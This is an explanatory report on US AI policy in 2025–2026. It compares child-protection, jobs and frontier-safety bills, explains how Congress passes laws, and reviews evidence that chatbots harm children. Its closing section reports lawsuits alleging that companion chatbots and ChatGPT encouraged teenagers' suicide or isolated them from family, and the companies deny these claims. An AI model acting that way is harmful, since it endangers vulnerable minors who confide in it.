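# Child protection, jobs and safety: three agendas for AI policy in US politics

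## What are the three agendas, and what does it take to turn them into law?

In 2025 and 2026, members of the US Congress and the White House proposed many rules for artificial intelligence (AI). By mid-September 2026, lawmakers in both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three subjects recur in these proposals: children who use AI chatbots, workers whose jobs AI takes over, and severe harm from the most capable AI models (models are the trained systems that power chatbots and other AI products).

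The child-protection agenda covers proposals to protect minors from AI chatbots, AI-generated sexual images and related online harms. Many of these proposals concern companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The jobs agenda covers proposals to measure, slow, tax or compensate for displacement, meaning the loss of work to AI, whether people are laid off or never hired. The safety agenda covers proposals to limit severe harm from frontier models, whoever the victim is. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and bills usually define them by the computing power used to train them or by the size of their developer. The central concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties, very large damage or the loss of human control over an AI system, though each bill sets its own threshold for what counts as catastrophic.

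Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has sponsored a bill for each agenda. His child-protection bill, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (GUARD Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar minors from companion chatbots and make companies check users' ages. His jobs bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make public companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they laid off because of AI. His safety bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would bar developers from releasing the largest models unless they take part in a federal testing program.

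Democrats signed on to all of them. Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Mark Warner of Virginia both joined Hawley on the GUARD Act. Blumenthal also joined him on the testing bill, and Warner on the layoffs bill. Of the GUARD Act's 19 original cosponsors, 13 were Democrats. A senator's party is therefore a weak guide to which agenda they support. The gap is wider between the program the Trump administration sent to Congress and the one Warner published in reply.

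### The White House framework and Warner's framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, is a short list of recommendations for legislation. It created no legal obligations, and *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, treats it as a request to Congress. The recommendations fall under seven headings: children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce training, and preemption (federal law overriding state laws on the same subject).

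The White House framework addresses severe risk in only one recommendation, under the heading "communities". It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, and that they plan for any national security concerns in consultation with developers. The framework contains no requirement to test a model before release, report accidents or admit outside auditors, and it does not mention loss of control. It also recommends that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI and that states not regulate AI development at all, which would leave less room for safety rules.

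Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded the same day. In the *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), he said the document took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance." He agreed that security agencies should plan for threats from advanced AI. By his account, the Intelligence Committee had passed bills requiring such planning two years in a row, and President Trump's allies in Congress had killed the provisions both times.

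In July 2026 Sen. Warner published his own program, *A Framework for America's AI Future*. The accompanying release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), presents six new bills along with earlier ones. The timing was partly electoral. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes AI as a defining issue of his reelection campaign in Virginia, where data centers and jobs are central to the debate.

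| Subject | White House, March 2026 | Warner, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Age checks such as a parent's attestation; parental controls; product features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm | Federal tests of whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images; no federal purchases of models that can; a right for survivors to sue |
| Jobs | AI training within existing education and workforce programs; more federal study of how AI changes tasks | A temporary fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep or redeploy staff |
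| Severe risk | Security agencies that understand frontier models and plan for concerns | Mandatory tests before release, under the National Security Agency; a public registry of frontier models; a database for voluntary incident reports |
| State AI laws | Preemption of laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions | No bill on the subject |
| Other subjects | Data centers, copyright, free speech, access to federal data | Data centers, competition among AI agents, doctoral training |

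The two programs are most alike on children, where both are milder than Hawley's GUARD Act. Neither proposes to ban companion chatbots for minors, although Warner supports that ban as a cosponsor of the act. The White House also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" for companies.

On jobs, the White House and Warner differ mainly over money. The White House wants "non-regulatory methods" and names no new source of funds. Warner would suspend bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets businesses deduct more of an asset's cost early on, for the equipment inside AI data centers. The suspension would last five years, and the revenue would go into his fund. A board with equal numbers from employers, labor and government would run the fund. Another of his six bills would let data centers keep bonus depreciation if they earn a high environmental rating, so Congress would have to reconcile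 the two bills before passing both.

The documents differ most on severe risk. Warner's proposal would require developers to submit frontier models for testing before the public could use them, while the White House's would have the government learn more about such models without placing any new duty on their developers.

### What the three-way division leaves out

Child protection, jobs and safety are one way to sort AI proposals. Congress has no official scheme like this, and others sort the same bills differently. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, uses five categories. One of them, "Mitigating Harms", groups Hawley's bill on layoff reports with a bill on parental consent for chatbots and two bills on copyright. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, organized his program around corporate power. His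 office's *Senator Markey Releases "The AI Accountability Agenda"* (2026) describes a plan for "taking power back from Big Tech", with a new bill to make data centers pay for clean energy.

Some large subjects fall outside the three agendas. One is data centers. The White House and Warner both addressed their demand for electricity, and Warner also addressed their demand for water. Another is copyright. The CLEAR Act in the Senate would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and the TRAIN Act in the House would let copyright owners subpoena training records. Limits on exporting advanced AI chips, chiefly to China, are a separate area of trade and security policy.

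Other bills fit two or more agendas. Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act is a safety bill, but its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes significant erosion of "healthy labor markets" alongside loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure. The American Leadership in AI Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, combines technical measures of AI safety with a federal research hub on job displacement and a right to sue over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images). Despite its title, Warner's SAFE AI Act is his bill on images of child sexual abuse and does not address catastrophic risk.

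### How a bill becomes law

A federal law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and, in nearly every case, the president. The Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff advise Congress, describes the usual steps in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) and stresses that many bills depart from them.

Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber normally refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. To advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Hawley's GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, his layoffs bill to Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and his testing bill to Commerce,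 Science, and Transportation, so each agenda can advance or stall for reasons that have little to do with the others. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026, as Hawley announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee sent the bill on with an entirely new text, which made it eligible for a vote on the Senate floor, though many bills that reach that point never get one.

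In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what comes to a vote. They can use a fast procedure called "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of the members voting, or they can have the Rules Committee write special terms for debating a bill, which then needs only a simple majority. A united majority can therefore pass a bill quickly, but its leaders can also keep a bill from reaching the floor. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At the time, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill.

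Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where the rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore delay a final vote indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. To overcome it, supporters must invoke cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths of the Senate agree, usually 60 of 100 senators, debate can continue for no more than 30 hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. Supporters often need one three-fifths vote to start considering the bill and another to bring it to a final vote. A contested AI bill therefore needs votes from both parties unless one party holds 60 seats.

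Cloture takes days of floor time, so the Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and the request succeeds unless someone objects. On September 30, 2026, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported the next day in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

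If a senator objects to a request for unanimous consent, the majority leader can still bring up the bill and seek cloture, but this takes floor time that other bills also need. Often no one makes the request, because a senator has placed a hold by telling the leader in advance that he or she would object.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first has passed. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. For example, the House passed a package of children's online safety measures by an overwhelming margin in late June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. Despite the large majorities for both, lawmakers would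 still have to settle the differences, as Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely does, so sponsors usually try to accommodate the president's position beforehand. This gives the March framework more influence than its legal status alone would give it.

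A proposal that cannot get floor time on its own may pass as part of a must-pass bill, one that Congress is nearly certain to enact, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Senate rules make this easier because they generally allow amendments unrelated to the bill's subject. House rules normally require amendments to be related, though leaders can waive that requirement. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill is faster, but negotiators decide which additions stay in the final text.

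Adding preemption to a bill on any of the three agendas may win over lawmakers who want one national standard and lose those who want to keep their states' laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft Senate bill of September 2026 would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against specified harms. The amended GUARD Act leaves state laws in place. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that companies would still face different rules in different states.

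The White House's version of preemption would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, but would override state safety rules for the development of AI models. ZwillGen thinks sweeping preemption may be the hardest part of the framework to enact, because members of Congress often remain loyal to their states' interests. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt at preemption 99 to 1 in 2025.

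Finally, every bill has a deadline. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill remains pending only until the last session of that Congress ends, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) explains. After that, even a bill that has cleared committee is "considered dead" unless a member reintroduces it, according to *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010), from Sen. Bingaman's office. The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Until then it can still pass bills, including in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members. Once Congress has adjourned for good, the president can also defeat a bill by not signing it. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. Any of Hawley's three bills that does not become law in this Congress must be reintroduced in the next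 one and referred to committee again.

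## What would the child-protection bills require of chatbot companies?

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads an app that offers an AI friend with a name, a personality and a memory of earlier chats. Hawley's GUARD Act would require the company to refuse the teenager access. Several other bills before Congress would allow access but regulate how the app behaves and what a parent can control. The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a broader duty of care on online platforms, and another group of bills would let families sue after a child is harmed.

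### A ban on companion chatbots for minors

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) covers anyone who offers an AI chatbot to the public. In the version that the Judiciary Committee approved, an "AI companion" is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two tests. Either it shows lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it has a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". The app in the example would easily meet this definition.

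The company would have to require each user to open an account, and verify with reasonable certainty that the user is an adult before allowing access to the app. A typed birth date would not be enough. The company could accept a government ID, rely on a bank, phone operating system or app store that has already checked one, or use "any other commercially reasonable method". It would have to refuse access to anyone the check shows to be under 18, with no exception for parental approval. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, the company would also have to freeze existing accounts until their users proved their age in the same way.

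The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation, but not for money. The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offense. Both would apply to every kind of chatbot. A company would commit the first if it knew or recklessly disregarded that its chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them sexual material. The second applies the same standard to a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces suicide, self-injury or violence by minors. Every chatbot would also have to tell all users, including adults, that it is an AI system and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

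Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates think the bill's broad language could keep minors from using chatbots for homework help, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*. They also expect the steep fines to make companies restrict even basic AI tools. The committee met part of this objection by requiring accounts and age checks only for companion chatbots, whereas Hawley's original text required them for every AI chatbot. A tutoring program that keeps to schoolwork should now fall outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because people also confide in them, and a company that is unsure would have a strong reason to block minors. In the same rewrite, the committee raised the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000.

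### The dispute over age verification

A company cannot turn minors away without checking everyone's age, so much of the opposition concerns the privacy of adults. The Record describes users having to produce ID, biometric data or financial data every time they talk to a companion. The bill would require less than that, with one check when the user opens an account and further checks "periodically", at intervals it does not specify. Companies would be allowed to collect only the data needed for the check, and would have to encrypt it in transit, keep it no longer than necessary and never sell it. These rules would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because a company or its contractor would still handle proof of who wants to use an app built for intimate conversation.

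Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the think tank ITIF, accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for rules on chatbots, but opposes age checks for all users. Instead, she wants Congress to require device operating systems to include an opt-in "trustworthy child flag." A parent would set the flag once on a child's phone, which would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would collect no extra personal data. The flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on. A 15-year-old with an unflagged phone would be treated as an adult, but would still be locked out under the GUARD Act.

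The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, takes a middle course. Companies would treat every user as a child by default and use age-estimation technology to tell children's accounts from adults'. They could also rely on an age signal from a phone's operating system or an app store, and if two signals conflicted, the younger age would count. An adult whom the software misclassifies as a child could still use the child's version of the chatbot, so an error does less harm than under a ban.

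The package the House passed in June does not require chatbot companies to check users' ages. Its chatbot rules apply only if a company knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) reports that some commenters expect social platforms, which face the same standard under the package, to adopt age checks anyway. A platform that never checked would risk a finding that it should have known a user was a minor.

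Age checks also raise a free-speech problem. Courts have held that the checks can keep minors from protected speech and burden adults who want to use the same services, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adult websites verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it advances an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. That case concerned sexual material that is obscene for minors. Outside that area, some courts have applied strict scrutiny, a harder test to pass, and struck down limits on minors' access to online platforms.

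Most of what a companion chatbot produces is not obscene, so the Texas ruling gives the GUARD Act limited support. The bill's findings describe protecting children from AI companions as "a compelling governmental interest", the kind of interest strict scrutiny requires. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the maker of the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

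Congress has had trouble agreeing on age checks even for pornography. The House package would apply a rule like Texas's nationwide. A Senate measure on the same subject failed to leave committee in August because the committee lacked a quorum (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

### Design duties and parental controls

Four measures would let minors use companion chatbots but regulate the product. The first is the SAFE KIDS Act. The second is the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), which Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in July. The third is the SAFE BOTs Act, a chatbot title in the U.S. House of Representatives' *KIDS Act* (2026), the package passed in June. The fourth is the CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, which relies mainly on parents.

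The table shows how the first three would apply to the 15-year-old's app and adds SB 243, a California law in force since January 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, would enforce all three federal measures.

| Measure | Before the first chat | During a long chat | If the teenager mentions suicide | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE KIDS Act | Estimate the user's age; treat the user as a child unless verified as an adult | Repeat that the chatbot is AI at least every 30 minutes | Refer to crisis services; alert a parent with a linked account if the risk is imminent | FTC; $1,000 per violation per user, or $10,000 for the gravest willful violations |
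| CHAT Act 2.0 | Ask for age and birth date; obtain a parent's contact details | Repeat that the chatbot is AI every 60 minutes; suggest a break every 90 | Refer to the 988 crisis line; notify a parent | FTC and state attorneys general |
| House KIDS Act | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, if the company knows or should know the user is under 17 | Advise a break after 3 hours without interruption | Show how to reach a crisis hotline | FTC and state attorneys general |
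| California SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, if the company knows the user is a minor | Repeat this and suggest a break at least every 3 hours | Refer to crisis services | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

These measures cover different products and ages. The SAFE KIDS Act applies to almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, including general assistants. The CHAT Act 2.0 applies to chatbots whose main purpose is education, companionship or therapy, and expressly excludes productivity and research tools. A general assistant might therefore not be covered, even if a teenager used it as a friend. The House bill covers most consumer chatbots but defines a minor as someone under 17, so 17-year-olds would not be protected.

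The CHAT Act 2.0 sorts chatbots into three tiers. Tutoring programs face the lightest rules, followed by companions. The third tier is therapy chatbots, which minors could use only under the supervision of a licensed professional. The app in the example is a companion, so it could not keep any memory of earlier conversations with a minor, except what the company needs to comply with the law. This would remove one of the features that made the app attractive. The company would also have to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from creating emotional dependency or simulating a romance with a minor.

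All of this depends on the teenager giving a true age. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) lists "age verification measures" among the bill's provisions, but the bill's text requires only an "age assurance" that includes the user's age and birth date, and does not specify how companies should check them. A 15-year-old who entered an earlier birth year might get the adult version, and the company would never contact the parent.

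The SAFE KIDS Act puts more of the work on the company. Before offering a chatbot to children, the company would have to assess the risks, put safeguards in place and publish a child safety policy. It would repeat the assessment every year and before any major update. An independent auditor would test the chatbot annually through controlled accounts, at the company's expense. The auditor could not have taken money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years. The FTC would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. Penalties would be charged per user, so a company that failed to maintain one safeguard for a million users would face $1 billion in penalties.

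The act also bars companies from knowingly or recklessly allowing certain outputs, including claims to be conscious, encouragement to keep secrets from parents, and role-play that "materially interferes with real-world relationships". Loose drafting weakens the list, because the act presents each item as an example of output that would lead a child to believe the chatbot is human. A company could therefore argue that a simulated romance is lawful as long as the app keeps reminding the teenager that it is software.

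The bills also differ on what parents would be told. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require companies to notify a parent whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts to a companion chatbot. The SAFE KIDS Act would limit alerts to parents who have linked accounts or set controls, and to cases of imminent suicide risk or harm connected with the chatbot. Companies would have to tell the child in advance that a parent may receive alerts. The act makes an exception where an alert would be against the child's interest, which matters for teenagers whose distress comes from home. It would also let parents see which chatbots a child talks to and for how long, but would not require companies to show them the conversations.

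The House's chatbot title requires much less of companies. It bars chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed professionals, and companies must adopt reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. It has no rules on romantic role-play or emotional dependency, and it does not require companies to alert parents. Another part of the package orders a four-year federal study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

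The CHATBOT Act, as Cruz introduced it in the Senate in April, would require family accounts for children and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. The 15-year-old could use the app only after a parent agreed. According to Ambrose, parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents. *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the Senate committee's announcement of its August 5 votes, lists an amended version of the bill. It also lists two other AI bills, Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and one on AI toys.

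Ambrose objects to much of the stricter bills. She advises lawmakers against restricting content, regulating time limits or banning targeted advertising, and argues that parental controls suit different families better than uniform rules do. Curtis argues for uniform rules on the grounds that parents "deserve confidence" in the products themselves, as he put it in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Under his bill, a company could not defend itself against most liability claims by pointing out that a parent had used, changed or switched off the controls.

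The legal risk also varies with the type of rule. The Congressional Research Service says courts may apply a lenient test when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its product. A notice that a chatbot is AI seems to fit that description. Some limits on design features may not restrict speech. Rules that single out particular content can trigger strict scrutiny, so the SAFE KIDS Act's list of banned material is more vulnerable to legal challenge than its audits or time-limit tools.

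### State laws already in force

Companies already face some of these duties under state law. California's SB 243 makes operators of companion chatbots maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and publish it online. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not ban companions for minors or require age checks or parental controls. Its main difference from the federal bills is that an injured user can sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act.

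New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and reminders that the user is not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces it. Utah and Illinois started by regulating AI therapy. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of what users tell them. Illinois prohibits companies from offering AI therapy in place of a licensed professional.

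More state laws may follow. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. The main federal bills would do little to prevent the patchwork of rules that ITIF objects to. The GUARD Act and the SAFE KIDS Act both leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well as they do. The House package overrides only state laws that conflict with it, and lets states give minors greater protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called that approach "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*.

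### A duty of care

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) deals mainly with social media, and the Senate passed an earlier version in 2024. The current Senate bill would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" when they create and implement design features, to prevent and mitigate specified harms to minors. Such a rule lets the government ask whether a reasonably careful company would have released an endless feed or a late-night notification, given what it knew about the risk to children. It does not specify which features a company must build or how often it must show a warning.

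The House package contains its own version of KOSA, which would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four types of harm: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; and financial harm from deception. The list does not include depression, eating disorders or suicide. Another clause says the section does not "impose a duty of care" on platforms.

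Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Crowell & Moring identifies the lack of a duty of care as the most significant point of contention. A platform could comply with the section on the four harms by enforcing reasonable policies, even if its design kept children online to the point of illness. But "toothless" is an overstatement, because the House bill requires protective default settings for minors, tools for parents and a yearly independent audit, and state attorneys general could seek damages for their residents.

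The breadth of the duty worries some Democrats as well. In Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Markey warned that officials could turn the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, and said the FTC under Trump was already targeting transgender children. The fear is that a hostile regulator would treat material that supports them as a harm that platforms must prevent. As introduced in 2025, the Senate bill included a safeguard against this, forbidding enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech. Its sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, stress the demands of bereaved parents, saying in Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) that "heartbroken parents" had asked Congress to act for years.

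KOSA might not change anything for the 15-year-old's app. The House version covers only platforms whose primary purpose is sharing user-generated content and whose users can find and follow one another. The Senate bill, as introduced, also defined online platforms largely by user-generated content. An app that offers only private conversations with an AI would probably fall outside both. A social network with a built-in AI companion would have to comply, and so might an app whose users publish characters for others to talk to.

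### Lawsuits and criminal law

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The act would not regulate the app in advance, but if the 15-year-old came to harm, the family could argue that the company had designed the companion carelessly. Some courts may accept such claims without a new law. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case allowed claims over the app's design to proceed under ordinary product liability law. The act would give families in every state the same basis for a suit.

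Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes two more bills from Hawley and Durbin on access to the courts. One would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The same bill would also penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material.

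The other bill, introduced in November 2026, would stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses when a minor has been harmed online. These clauses, which are in many companies' terms of service, make users agree, before any dispute arises, to settle claims in private arbitration and give up the right to go to court. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate panel that victims who can press their claims only in private arbitration have "a right in name only." The hearing focused on the gaming platform Roblox, which responded that a legal position on arbitration "is not a measure of a company's safety record."

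Two further measures deal with sexual images, such as a nude that a classmate makes from the teenager's photo with an AI tool and then posts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image, with up to three years in prison if the victim is a minor. Platforms that host users' content must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty. The DEFIANCE Act, which has passed only the Senate, would let victims sue over AI-made intimate images, including when someone makes or possesses one and intends to disclose it. As introduced, it set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

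Both measures deal mainly with the people who make or share an image and the platforms that host it. The SAFE KIDS Act would instead bar chatbot providers from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that helps any user create sexualized depictions of a child. A willful violation would cost the provider $10,000 per user.

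## How good is the evidence that AI chatbots harm children?

The child-protection bills assume that chatbots can harm children. Families describe such harm in lawsuits, sometimes citing long chat logs, and researchers have shown that some chatbots give dangerous answers to users who present themselves as minors. Neither kind of evidence shows how often harm occurs, or whether a particular child would have been safe without the chatbot.

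### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly to look things up and get help with schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a national Pew Research Center survey with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. About three in ten teenagers used a chatbot daily, and far fewer had turned to one for emotional support. Only about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots.

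Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a much higher figure for companions. The organization does advocacy as well as research, and it supports banning these products for minors. Its questionnaire defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the definition could include general tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, the group's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that the high result might mean some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Robb's slides show that the organization tried to prevent this by telling respondents that the questionnaire was not about homework helpers.

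A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included children as young as nine.

| Survey | Children questioned | Dates | Use chatbots | Social or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 1,458, aged 13–17 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 64% | 16% for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense, companions | 1,060, aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | Not comparable | 72% had used an AI companion |
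| Common Sense, all AI | 1,204, aged 9–17 | March 2026 | 67% | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed feelings or personal problems |

The share of children who confide in AI could be about one in eight or one in three, depending on what a survey asks, how old the children are and when it was carried out. Even the lower figure would be more than two million American teenagers.

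In the 2026 survey, 17% of the 823 children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult, so parents' complaints probably understate the problem. But the question did not distinguish a swear word from sexual role-play, and the answers cannot show how many of the children were harmed.

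In the same survey, children who used AI more often were more likely to feel lonely. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media points out that lonely children may seek support from AI, or that relying on AI may replace healthier ways of coping. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions each child only once.

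### What the lawsuits allege, and where they stand

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been struggling with his mental health and had used the company's companion app, Character.AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of several suits alleging that the company's chatbot encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed despite the company's free-speech defense.

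She also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, wrote that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" that Google knew of the product's harms. That standard is easy to meet, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The decision allowed Garcia to try to prove her case.

She never had to, because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement leaves the causal question open, because companies settle weak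 claims to avoid cost and publicity as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict.

The second prominent case is still open. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

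OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still, at other points in the same conversations, make a suicidal person more isolated or more determined. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT either, since a bad answer is most likely to hurt people who are already at risk.

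A California court has coordinated the Raine case with similar suits, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 cases before one judge, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some involve adult plaintiffs or harms other than suicide. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from product liability law's stricter standards. The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects.

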